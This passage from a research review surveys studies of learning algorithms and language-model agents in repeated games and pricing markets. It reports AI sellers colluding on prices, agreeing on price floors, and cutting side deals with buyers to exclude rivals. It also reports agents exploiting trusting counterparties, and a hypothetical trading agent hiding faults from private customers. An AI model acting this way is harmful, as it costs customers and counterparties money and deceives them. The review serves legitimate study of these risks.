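Weis and colleagues' records of individual games fit this prediction. Partway through training in the mixed pool, agents of both kinds tried to extort their counterparties at the start of a game, which led to more cooperation between learners. When an agent recognized a fixed strategy that did not behave like tit for tat, it defected at a high rate. The learners therefore often exploited the fixed strategies that helped them cooperate with one another.

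A trading agent that learned in this way might deal fairly with a fleet buyer's learning agent but hide faults from a private customer who trusts every description. A developer that tested it only against other learning agents would not notice. Cooperation between rival sellers' agents could also come at their customers' expense.

The training pool was also unlike a real market. Only about one in 10,000 of its fixed strategies would cooperate more than 90% of the time after every possible outcome, whereas a shop's agent might meet trusting customers every day and get much more practice in exploiting them.

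### From small networks to language models

Weis and colleagues argue that their results could extend to large AI models, which already adapt to the text they are given and train on varied behavior. Their own networks were tiny, with 128 units in the layer that stores information about the game so far. They also cite two 2025 papers, by Piche and others and by Segura and others, that apply opponent shaping to language models. They group both with earlier methods, which either model how the partner learns or separate naive learners from the agents that shape them, so neither paper tests the simpler mixed pool.

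*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that letting language models see more past rounds can erode cooperation. It tested models in four social dilemmas, varying the history they saw from none to 80 rounds. When they answered without reasoning first, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout cooperated almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma, however much history they saw. In another dilemma, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100% of the time with no history, 0.2% with one past round, 99.3% with three and 0% with five. With 80 rounds it averaged 67%, but results varied so much between runs that two of the three may have ended in near-total cooperation and the third in near-total defection.

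Neither pattern looks like the steady adaptation that Weis and colleagues' explanation requires. The constant cooperation also doesn't show whether the models would retaliate if a partner defected.

Further training may strengthen the effect of memory. *Coopshift* (2026) compared versions of language models from different stages of training and found that post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, amplifies the memory curse. This doesn't refute Weis and colleagues, because ordinary post-training doesn't involve practice against a mixed pool of partners. A direct test would be to train a language model in such a pool and measure separately how it treats another learner, a tit-for-tat player and an unconditional cooperator.

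## Pricing algorithms: simulations and market data on collusion

When learning agents cooperated in those training experiments, nobody outside the game lost anything. But when rival sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more. Collusion is cooperation of this kind, among sellers or among buyers, at the expense of the parties they trade with. In a pricing game, each seller's counterparty is its rival, and the customers are third parties who can only choose whether to buy.

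### Price competition as a repeated dilemma

Suppose two shops sell slightly different versions of a product that costs them $1.00, and each of 1,000 customers buys one version or neither. In the market simulated in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), both shops would charge about $1.47, the competitive price, if each set its most profitable price given the other's. Their combined profit is highest when both charge about $1.93, the price a monopolist owning both shops would choose. The table gives shop A's profit first.

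| | Shop B charges $1.93 | Shop B charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A charges $1.93** | $337, $337 | $115, $368 |
| **Shop A charges $1.47** | $368, $115 | $222, $222 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means charging the high price. Repetition makes that price easy to sustain. A shop can gain at most about $76 in one period by charging around $1.65 while its rival charges $1.93, but it then loses $115 in every later period in which both charge $1.47.

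When both shops charge $1.93, customers pay 31% more than the competitive price, and the share who buy anything falls from 94% to 73%. A shop that expects its rival to retaliate against a price cut keeps its price up, which helps the rival and harms customers. If it instead expects the rival to charge $1.93 no matter what, it will undercut the rival, which harms the rival and helps customers.

### Algorithms that learned to punish price cuts

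Calvano and colleagues let two algorithms set prices in this market. Each used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table of values Q(*s*, *a*), which estimate the total present and future profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*. Here the situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices there were 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. After each period, the algorithm updated one entry:

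new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (profit + *δ* × highest Q in the new situation)

The learning rate *α* sets the weight on new experience, and *δ* sets the weight on future profit. The algorithm at first chose prices entirely at random, then chose the price with the highest estimate more and more often.

The algorithms could not communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance, yet their profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the settings. In the main version the figure was 85%, which would give each shop in the example about $320 instead of the $222 it would earn under competition. The figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

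High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the algorithms might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price too, and the two then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to the old level within five to seven periods. In sessions where both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the algorithms had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

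These algorithms behave like counterparties that retaliate briefly. Grim trigger, which punishes a defection permanently, never appeared. Both algorithms experimented with random prices during training, so a permanent punishment would soon have trapped them at low prices.

The starting values in the table amount to an assumption about the rival. In the main version, Calvano and colleagues set them as if the rival priced at random. They also tried values chosen for a rival who always charges the competitive price, and values chosen for one who plays grim trigger. The sellers' share of the extra profit was lowest in these two versions but stayed above 70%. This is one of the few experiments to vary something close to a prior, and the effect was small because the algorithms learned for so long. In the main version, the starting value made up only about 3% of an entry's final value, even for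 entries the algorithm reached only by chance. A trading agent that meets each counterparty a few times would depend far more on its starting assumption.

### Whether collusion survives a new rival

The algorithms learned very slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to converge at intermediate settings. That would take years even if each period lasted only a few minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their algorithms in simulation before using them. They add that millions of interactions can occur in days or hours in financial markets, although sellers there usually have less power over prices.

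*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that, in some runs, more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster than Q-learning did in the same market. It also points out that an algorithm can't learn to collude while its rival sets prices at random, because that rival never punishes a price cut.

Another difficulty is that an algorithm trained in simulation will face a different rival in the market. To test this, Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners that had learned in the same way but in other pairs. The sellers' share of the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before in less than a tenth of the original training time. The algorithms had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular partner, so their expectations were wrong for others. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*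 (2025), a survey, describes a similar breakdown in other research when trained policies moved from a simulation to the market. It also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

Some high prices may come from the similarity of the algorithms rather than from punishment. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, describe earlier research on pairs of identical algorithms with no random element. Both always try the same price at the same time, so neither learns what it would earn by undercutting the other. Prices stay high even though neither algorithm reasons about its counterparty. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found that random variation in when each seller updates its price can weaken collusion between Q-learning algorithms.

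Collusion may also fail between different kinds of algorithms. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a language model based on DeepSeek-R1 with a Q-learning algorithm, which either kept learning or stayed fixed. In ten runs of 1,000 periods for each version, the pair never reached sustained collusion. The language model tried to establish higher prices, but the Q-learning algorithm did not respond.

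Studies disagree on how easily a rival could take advantage of a trained algorithm. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) trained Q-learning sellers in the same way as Calvano and colleagues and concluded from their reactions to price changes that they were easy to fool. But in the main version of Calvano and colleagues' experiment, each algorithm earned on average only 0.2% less than it could have earned by responding perfectly to its partner, so a better replacement would have gained almost nothing. That calculation assumes that the partner has stopped learning, and a rival that can influence what an algorithm learns has more to gain.

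### Pricing against a predictable learner

A seller that doesn't know its market may reasonably use a no-regret algorithm, which is guaranteed to earn nearly as much on average over a long period as it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. But a rival that knows about this guarantee can predict how the algorithm will respond.

Suppose one customer a day buys from the cheaper of two shops and will pay up to $10. The shops have no costs, charge whole-dollar prices, and share the sale equally if their prices match. Ordinary competition would bring the price down to $1 or $2, so neither shop could earn more than $1 a day. Shop A knows that shop B uses a no-regret algorithm. Every morning it tosses a coin and charges either $5 or $10. These are shop B's best options:

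| Shop B charges | Shop B's average daily earnings |
|---|---|
| $4 | $4.00 |
| $5 | $3.75 |
| $9 | $4.50 |
| $10 | $2.50 |

Shop B learns to charge $9. It makes the sale on half the days and earns $4.50 a day on average, while shop A sells at $5 on the other days and earns $2.50. The customer pays an average of $7.

Prices can be high even when one seller never threatens the other or looks at its prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that high prices result when one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other uses any policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would. Both sellers then earn a fixed fraction of what a monopolist would, however close to zero the competitive price is. The fractions in their proofs are small, but their numerical results suggest that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level.

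Shop A keeps its price high because it expects shop B to learn. If it thought shop B would charge $9 whatever happened, its best response would be to charge $8 every day. Shop B would then learn to undercut it, and the price would start to fall. Both shops gain from the high price at the customer's expense.

A predictable learner can also be exploited. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show that a player facing a no-regret learner can secure almost as much as if it had announced its strategy in advance and the learner had responded perfectly. Against common algorithms that favor whatever has worked best on average so far, the player can sometimes earn much more.

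In Deng and colleagues' example, the player earns nothing by announcing its best strategy, but it can earn about 1 a round by taking one action in the first half of the game and another in the second. The learner could also earn 1 a round in the second half by choosing an option that did badly in the first. Because of that poor record, the learner avoids the option almost until the end and earns close to nothing. It still has no regret, because no single option would have done better over the whole game. A stricter kind of algorithm, called no-swap-regret, checks separately whether each of its choices was the best one for the rounds in which it made that choice. Deng and colleagues prove that a player facing this kind of algorithm can earn no more than it could by announcing its strategy.

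Economists and computer scientists disagree about whether outcomes like shop A's count as collusion. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, argues that they don't, because collusion needs at least two willing parties and shop B is only doing what any good pricing algorithm would do in an unfamiliar market. The sellers' records support this distinction. Shop B charged $9 almost every day, so judging by its record, shop A could have earned $8 a day by charging $8, but it earned only $2.50. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) describes an audit based on this kind of shortfall, called regret, that would identify shop A, and notes that prices can't stay above the competitive level if both sellers pass. But Hartline warns that a regulator may struggle to tell a manipulative seller from one that is merely bad at pricing.

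### German petrol stations

Automated pricing was common before language models. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2015 sample of over 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, in which more than a third of the sellers had automated their prices. Evidence of its effect on real prices comes mainly from German petrol stations. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reports that Assad and colleagues studied local markets with two competing stations and found that profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* adds that margins rose gradually over a couple of years, about as long as human sellers have taken to learn to collude.

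The difference in margins between pairs with one adopter and pairs with two is consistent with the simulations, in which both sellers have to learn to punish price cuts, but it could have other explanations. Two stations with similar software might experiment with prices at the same time and never discover that undercutting is profitable. Stations also choose whether to adopt, so pairs in which both do may differ from other pairs in ways that affect margins.

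The study can't identify the software's assumptions about rival stations. A second station's adoption changes the population of rivals the first station faces, but it may not change what the first station's software predicts about them. Margins also don't show whether a price stayed high because the software predicted retaliation. To find out, researchers would need to inspect or change the software's predictions, but firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works.

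A single advanced seller is sometimes enough to raise prices. Lee cites Brown and MacKay's finding that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) likewise found in simulations that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion. The German result may therefore depend on the type of software as well as the number of stations using it.

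### Language models as sellers

Language models can collude without the long training that Q-learning needs. Lee describes how Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market for 300 periods. The agents were instructed to maximize long-run profit and could see recent prices and their own short notes. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how far they rose. In their notes, the agents often expressed concern about price wars. A seller that fears a price war presumably expects its rivals to retaliate, but a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its price.

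Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. In their written reasoning, agents that didn't know the other players' payoffs assumed they were the same as their own. If the results contradicted this, they gave the others' payoffs less weight.

In one of the games, two agents bid for network capacity and received shares in proportion to their bids. Each valued the full capacity at 2. In the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5, and each gets half the capacity for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, they still get half each, but each gains 0.9. The agents moved toward this kind of outcome, which Yao and colleagues describe as maximizing social welfare. Their measure leaves out the network operator, whose revenue would fall from 1.0 to 0.2. The agents gain at the operator's expense, as buyers do when they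 agree not to bid against one another.

The prompt in that game suggested the idea by telling the agents that everyone would gain from lower bids and advising them to punish anyone who exploited them. Agents told to consider only the current round played the Nash equilibrium instead.

In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded in an auction for eight rounds with instructions to maximize their own profit. They could send messages but didn't have to. Sellers often used the messages to agree on minimum prices or to take turns winning. OpenAI's o3 model rated each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

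When sellers could no longer message one another, some made deals with buyers instead. In one game, DeepSeek R1 told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked for 14, so that the two would trade at 32 and shut out the other sellers. The scores are only a rough measure of harm, because o3 looked for evidence of anti-competitive conduct and did not measure losses. The models date from 2025, and their prompt described risk checks as outside their responsibility, which may have made collusion more likely.

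Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested newer agents in a pricing game with three to eight sellers. All sellers had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. Without direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Agents have also coordinated prices in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business.

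Anthropic interprets the agents' identical prices as collusion, but sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price in a fully competitive market. The test for collusion is how far the price was above cost. The agents may also have matched prices because they thought alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a piece of work. Agents that think alike don't necessarily cooperate, though. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time.

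### Markets with several different models

Lee tested what happens when sellers use different models. Four sellers competed for 200 periods without communicating, and each used one of four inexpensive models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash. In this market the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table gives averages over 20 runs for eight of the eleven model combinations.

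| Sellers | Share of the extra monopoly profit earned | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

GPT sellers earned little because their prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, so their low profits were not a sign of competition. Customers were worse off in the all-GPT and all-Gemini markets than they would have been under a monopoly, but in the market with one of each model they did almost as well as under full competition.

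Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general; the effect depended on which models were present, particularly on their opening prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, whoever their rivals were. The prompt did not describe how rivals behave, so these prices reflect the models' own defaults. Prices fell over roughly the first 30 periods and then mostly held steady, so markets with a Gemini seller kept higher prices than they would otherwise have had. The evidence for individual combinations is fairly weak because none of the effects of mixing remained significant on Lee's main test after correcting for the number of comparisons, though the fully mixed market did pass a second test.

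These sellers kept prices high with much less punishment than the Q-learning algorithms used. When a rival undercut them after period 30, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. In the market that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini sellers 1.85. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek 87% of the extra monopoly profit per seller, compared with 59% for Gemini. Gemini was close to being exploitable by its rivals, and customers paid the high price it had helped set.

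Lee changed which models competed but not what they were told about one another, so the differences can't be traced to beliefs about rivals. Lee cites another experiment that paired models from different companies in a game where sellers choose quantities. Those pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so using models from different companies is not enough by itself to protect customers.

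## Language models in social dilemmas: what they believe about the other player

In a simulated market, many things besides a seller's beliefs about its rivals affect prices. Simpler games such as the prisoner's dilemma let researchers change only the other player, or only what they tell a model about that player.

### Tournaments against scripted opponents

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) repeated Axelrod's tournaments with language models among the entrants. The main tournaments began with two copies each of ten scripted strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model, for a total of 24 agents. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every agent played every other with the same payoffs as in the van example, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. The prompt told the models to maximize their score and gave them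 the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round. It did not describe the opponents, so the tournaments varied the actual population and the length of the matches.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

GPT-4o mini kept cooperating in the shortest matches and had died out by the third phase. Gemini grew from two copies to 16, and the other eight survivors used a version of tit for tat that defects first. Gemini was also quicker to exploit a cooperator in longer matches. In matches with a 25% chance of ending after each round, it returned to cooperation 13% of the time after a successful defection, compared with 56% for GPT-4o mini.

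We can't infer what Gemini believed about its opponents from its drop to 2% cooperation. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns an expected 4 points in total, while always defecting earns about 5.3. Defection therefore scores higher against both retaliatory and exploitable opponents. Gemini's written explanations fit this reading, since nearly all of those sampled from that tournament mentioned the chance of the match ending, but fewer than a third discussed the opponent's strategy.

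Beliefs matter more in the longer matches. If a match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, always defecting beats tit for tat only when more than 44% of opponents are exploitable. With a 25% chance, the threshold is 33%. The actual population contained no unconditional cooperators. One of the scripted strategies had an explicit prior and used Bayes' rule to choose among four possible types of opponent, then played a best response to the most likely one. It did best in the 10% tournament with these two models, growing from two copies to seven.

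Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran a tournament with only Gemini, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian strategy and a random player. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini recognized that its opponents were sophisticated. A simpler explanation is that most of its opponents cooperated and Gemini nearly always kept cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation, as it did in its other long matches. Because the researchers ran each tournament only once, small differences in the final populations mean little.

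These models are now old, and newer ones behave differently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among small OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over several generations. A firm that replaced its trading agent's model with a newer one from the same company could therefore give its customers a much more or less cooperative trading partner.

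The smaller models played one another as well as scripted strategies, but Claude Opus 4.6 and the other large models played only scripted strategies, usually once per combination. Gaps between large and small models, such as the one between Opus and GPT-5 Nano, may therefore partly reflect their different opponents.

Affonso also measured cooperation in the last of ten rounds, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and never in the last, much as the theory of Kreps and colleagues predicts for a player protecting a reputation. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may not have applied the reasoning that makes a final defection attractive. Claude's cooperation was conditional, since it cooperated in only 4.5%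 of rounds after an opponent had defected.

### New partners and visible records

A trading agent may meet a different counterparty every time but be able to see how that counterparty treated others. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this situation with repeated play against the same partner. They tested six models or model versions in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a price-cutting game called the traveler's dilemma. They told each model to maximize its own points.

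In the multi-round versions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and players could see what had happened in the last three rounds. The results below are on a scale where 0% is universal defection and 100% is universal cooperation.

| Situation | Average payoff on this scale |
|---|---|
| Single game | 7% |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 59% |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record visible | 32% |
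| The same, with the records of the partner's earlier partners too | 23% |

All the recent models defected almost every time in a single game. Records increased cooperation, but much less than a continuing relationship did. In theory, cooperation can survive in either setting if future rounds are likely enough.

The longer records reduced cooperation, even though they should have helped the models distinguish a player that cheats from one that defects only to punish cheats. The models may have handled the extra information badly. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. They may have taken a cooperative record as a sign of an easy target, but the difference could also be due to timing, since partners without a record appear mainly at the start, before anyone has been cheated.

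This suggests that good reviews may protect a trading agent's new counterparty less than the prospect of repeat business does. Two other arrangements did better than either. Letting players delegate their moves to a mediator with a published plan achieved 70%, and letting them agree on payments that depended on each side's actions achieved 80%.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned most. In repeated games with the same partner, average payoffs rose to 99% of the cooperative level. In games played only once, they fell from 7% to 2% because users switched away from the few cooperative agents. Choosing models by their earnings can therefore favor either cooperative or uncooperative agents, depending on whether their partners can respond in later rounds.

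### Telling a model that it faces itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, changed what they told a model about its partner, whereas the experiments above changed the partner itself. Two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each model received 10 points and chose how many to put in a shared pool, which grew by 60% and was split equally. A contributed point returns only 0.8 points to the contributor, so a selfish player should contribute nothing if its choice doesn't affect its partner's. But if the two players always choose alike, they should contribute everything, because each would then earn 16 points per round instead of 10.

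Long and Teplica had GPT-4o play Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick play Qwen3. Some prompts described the partner as another AI agent, and others falsely gave the model's own name as its partner's. The prompts also told each model to prioritize collective welfare, told it to prioritize its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. Long and Teplica then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, no reminders of the partner's identity and no request for written reasoning. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when it was told it was playing itself.

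| Model | Both told to favor collective welfare: original | Reworded | Both told to favor their own payoff: original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the original version, the label made selfish models more generous and public-spirited models less generous. Most of the effect disappeared with the new prompts, and several of the remaining differences were not statistically significant. The reminders may have caused part of the original effect. Claude sometimes treated them as a hint, and in one game it wrote that it had just received its seventh reminder of whom it was playing.

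Because the actual partners stayed the same, the first round gives fairly clean evidence that what a model is told about its partner can change its behavior. In the original version, first-round contributions differed by two or three points for every model except Llama, before any model had seen its partner's move. Later rounds are harder to interpret because each model was also responding to its partner's contributions.

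The effect changed direction again when four copies of one model actually played together. Claude copies told to favor collective welfare contributed up to 2.5 points more when they knew they were playing copies of themselves. Knowing a partner's name doesn't tell a model how that partner will play, so each model has to make its own assumption.

### Similarity scores from 0 to 100%

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave models more specific information. Nine models played a single prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection earned each 1. If only one player defected, it earned 3 and the other earned nothing. The prompt gave a percentage for how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem. It also stated that both were independently trying to maximize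 their own points and that the other player could see this percentage too.

The researchers tested every multiple of 10% from 0 to 100%, with ten samples for each. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The scores had very different effects:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.
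- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, when it did so 70% of the time, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, with a slight rise in cooperation as the score increased.

This is one of the clearest tests of telling models what to believe about the other player, because only the number changed. It covers only mimicking counterparties, though, so it doesn't show how the models would treat a partner described as exploitable.

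The models' written reasoning helps explain the differences. In every condition, the models cited their own payoff most often and rarely expressed concern for the other player's. As the score rose, more of the models argued that both players would probably make the same decision, so cooperating would give them a higher payoff. For most of the models, cooperation therefore seems to have depended on what they predicted the partner would do.

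At 100% similarity, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini sometimes reasoned that defection is better whatever the other player does, that an identical reasoner would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. Models that cooperated also expected the other player to match them. The models differed in whether they treated their own choice as evidence of the other player's, which is the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that more capable models tend to favor the evidential view, so small models such as these two may not be a good guide to larger ones.

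### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a variant of the Nash equilibrium. Suppose both players follow the same strategy and one considers switching. In a Nash equilibrium, that player assumes the other will not change, whereas in a similarity equilibrium, it assumes the other will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keep its current strategy. The shared strategy is an equilibrium if, under that assumption, the player does not expect to gain from any switch.

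If both players are defecting, switching to cooperation earns 2 with probability *b* and nothing otherwise, which beats the current payoff of 1 if *b* is above 50%. If both are cooperating, switching to defection earns 1 with probability *b* and 3 otherwise. The average is 3 − 2*b*, which beats the current payoff of 2 only if *b* is below 50%. Universal defection is therefore the only equilibrium of this kind when *b* is below 50%, and universal cooperation is the only one when *b* is above 50%. At *b* = 0 the concept is the same as Nash equilibrium, and at *b* = 1 exact copies choose whatever is best for them all.

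The van payoffs make the change more gradual because hiding a fault gains 2 against an honest partner but only 1 against a dishonest one. Two agents would always hide faults if *b* were at most 25% and always disclose them if *b* were at least 67%. Between those values they would disclose some of the time, for instance with a probability of two-thirds when *b* is 50%. The upper threshold is slightly lower than the 71% for trading with a likely copy, which applies if a partner that doesn't match the agent does the opposite.

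The models' assumptions about a partner that doesn't match their choice may help explain why they switched to cooperating between 60% and 80% similarity instead of at 50%. Most of their written calculations assumed that such a partner would always defect, which makes cooperation the better choice above 50% similarity in Kundu and colleagues' game. A few assumed that the partner would do the opposite of whatever the model did, which raises the threshold to 75%. In one example at 80% similarity, Claude used the second assumption, calculated that cooperation was worth 1.6 and defection 1.4, and cooperated.

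The equilibrium also predicts how models should respond to different payoffs. When the researchers made cooperation more valuable to the other player, the predicted threshold fell to 20% in one version and 10% in another. In these versions, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached nearly full cooperation at scores of 10% to 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't change the prediction, and it made no clear difference to the models' choices.

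Cooperation was harder to sustain in a three-player public goods game, even though the theoretical threshold was still 50%. Only Gemini cooperated at high rates once the score reached 60%. If each partner has a score of 50% and they decide independently, the chance that both follow a player's switch is only 25%.

### Responding to meaningless scores

A similarity score is useful only if it helps predict how the other player will act. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from a particular test, such as a set of moral dilemmas, a personality test or a difficult exam. Two of the supposed tests compared dice rolls or coin tosses unrelated to either player.

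Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally ignored the random scores, though when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini and Claude responded to the random scores much as they did to the other scores. Claude's cooperation now rose steadily with the score, so its earlier fall to zero depended on the wording of the prompt. In the first experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had cooperated even when told that a similarity score was unavailable.

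An unscrupulous counterparty could exploit this by persuading an agent running Gemini that the two were 90% similar and then defecting. The counterparty would earn 3 and the agent nothing. Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on scores that nobody can verify.

Even honest similarity scores can mislead. When models rated their similarity to other models after seeing those models' answers and explanations, they usually gave high scores, even to models that behaved very differently in the game. Models that played using these scores achieved between 40% and 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, depending on the test and on what they saw. When the scores instead measured how often two models gave the same answer, models achieved about 72% of the possible gain with tests of morality or personality. With the difficult exam they achieved less than 2%, because their answers differed so much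 that the models nearly always defected.

### Shared reasoning without shared identity

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel tested whether models favor copies of themselves or anyone who reasons as they do. They analyzed over 200,000 decisions by seven models, some of which included information about whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices would match their own as with a copy whose choices would match. Cooperation seems to depend on the expected match in behavior, which may explain why a name alone had such unstable effects in Long and Teplica's experiments.

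An agent might also infer similarity from experience. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents that plan optimally consistently settle into cooperation in simple social dilemmas. The researchers attribute this to each agent predicting its own future actions as well as everyone else's, while being uncertain about how it will decide. If past play suggests that the other player behaves like it, its own leaning toward cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too. According to Kundu and colleagues, agents in these experiments see either their full history with the other player or how both behaved against the same third parties. Such evidence is closer to what agents would have in a real market than a number in a prompt is, but a history also shows whether the other player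 retaliates, so it conveys more than similarity.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* found that, among 276 pairs of models, those with more similar internal representations cooperated more. But similarity can also lead to simultaneous defection, as it did among Anthropic's agents. If agents reason identically and each treats the others' next move as fixed, they can all decide to defect at the same time. Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro would both defect in the last round if they behaved as the model did in Affonso's games. An agent would have less reason to defect if it understood its own defection as a sign that the others would defect too.

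### Does written reasoning reveal a prior?

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 written explanations from the models and argue that these were part of how the models decided. In one case, Gemini miscalculated the expected length of a match as four rounds instead of 1.33 and, unusually for that tournament, cooperated. In a sample from all the tournaments, OpenAI's models retaliated after a defection 76% of the time when their explanations discussed the opponent's strategy and never when they didn't.

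This is weaker evidence than it appears. A model about to retaliate has an obvious reason to mention what its opponent did, so the decision could be shaping the explanation. The figure of zero also comes from only about 23 explanations. The two language models that classified the explanations used different criteria for what counted as discussing an opponent's strategy. One required a guess about the opponent's type, while the other accepted any response to the opponent's previous moves.

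Long and Teplica cite research showing that models' explanations often don't reflect how they reached their decisions. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) attributes models' cooperative or selfish behavior to statistical patterns from training rather than genuine intentions. Such a pattern can still act as a prior about other players, even if the model never states it.

Varying how much a model reasons is a better test of how reasoning affects its decisions than reading its written reasoning. Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini with four levels of reasoning, including one in which it gave only its decision. It responded to similarity scores in much the same way at every level, so it didn't need to write out an argument to act on them. However, the switch to cooperation was sharpest with the most reasoning.

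A model's choices can also be evidence of what it believes about the other player. Assuming the model is trying to maximize its own payoff, the point at which it switches from defection to cooperation as the payoffs change indicates the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating. The models' thresholds shifted when cooperation became more valuable, which is evidence of this kind. Researchers could estimate the share of exploitable counterparties that a trading agent assumes in the same way, by varying how much it could gain from cheating and how likely it is to meet the counterparty again.

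### Familiar games and changes of wording

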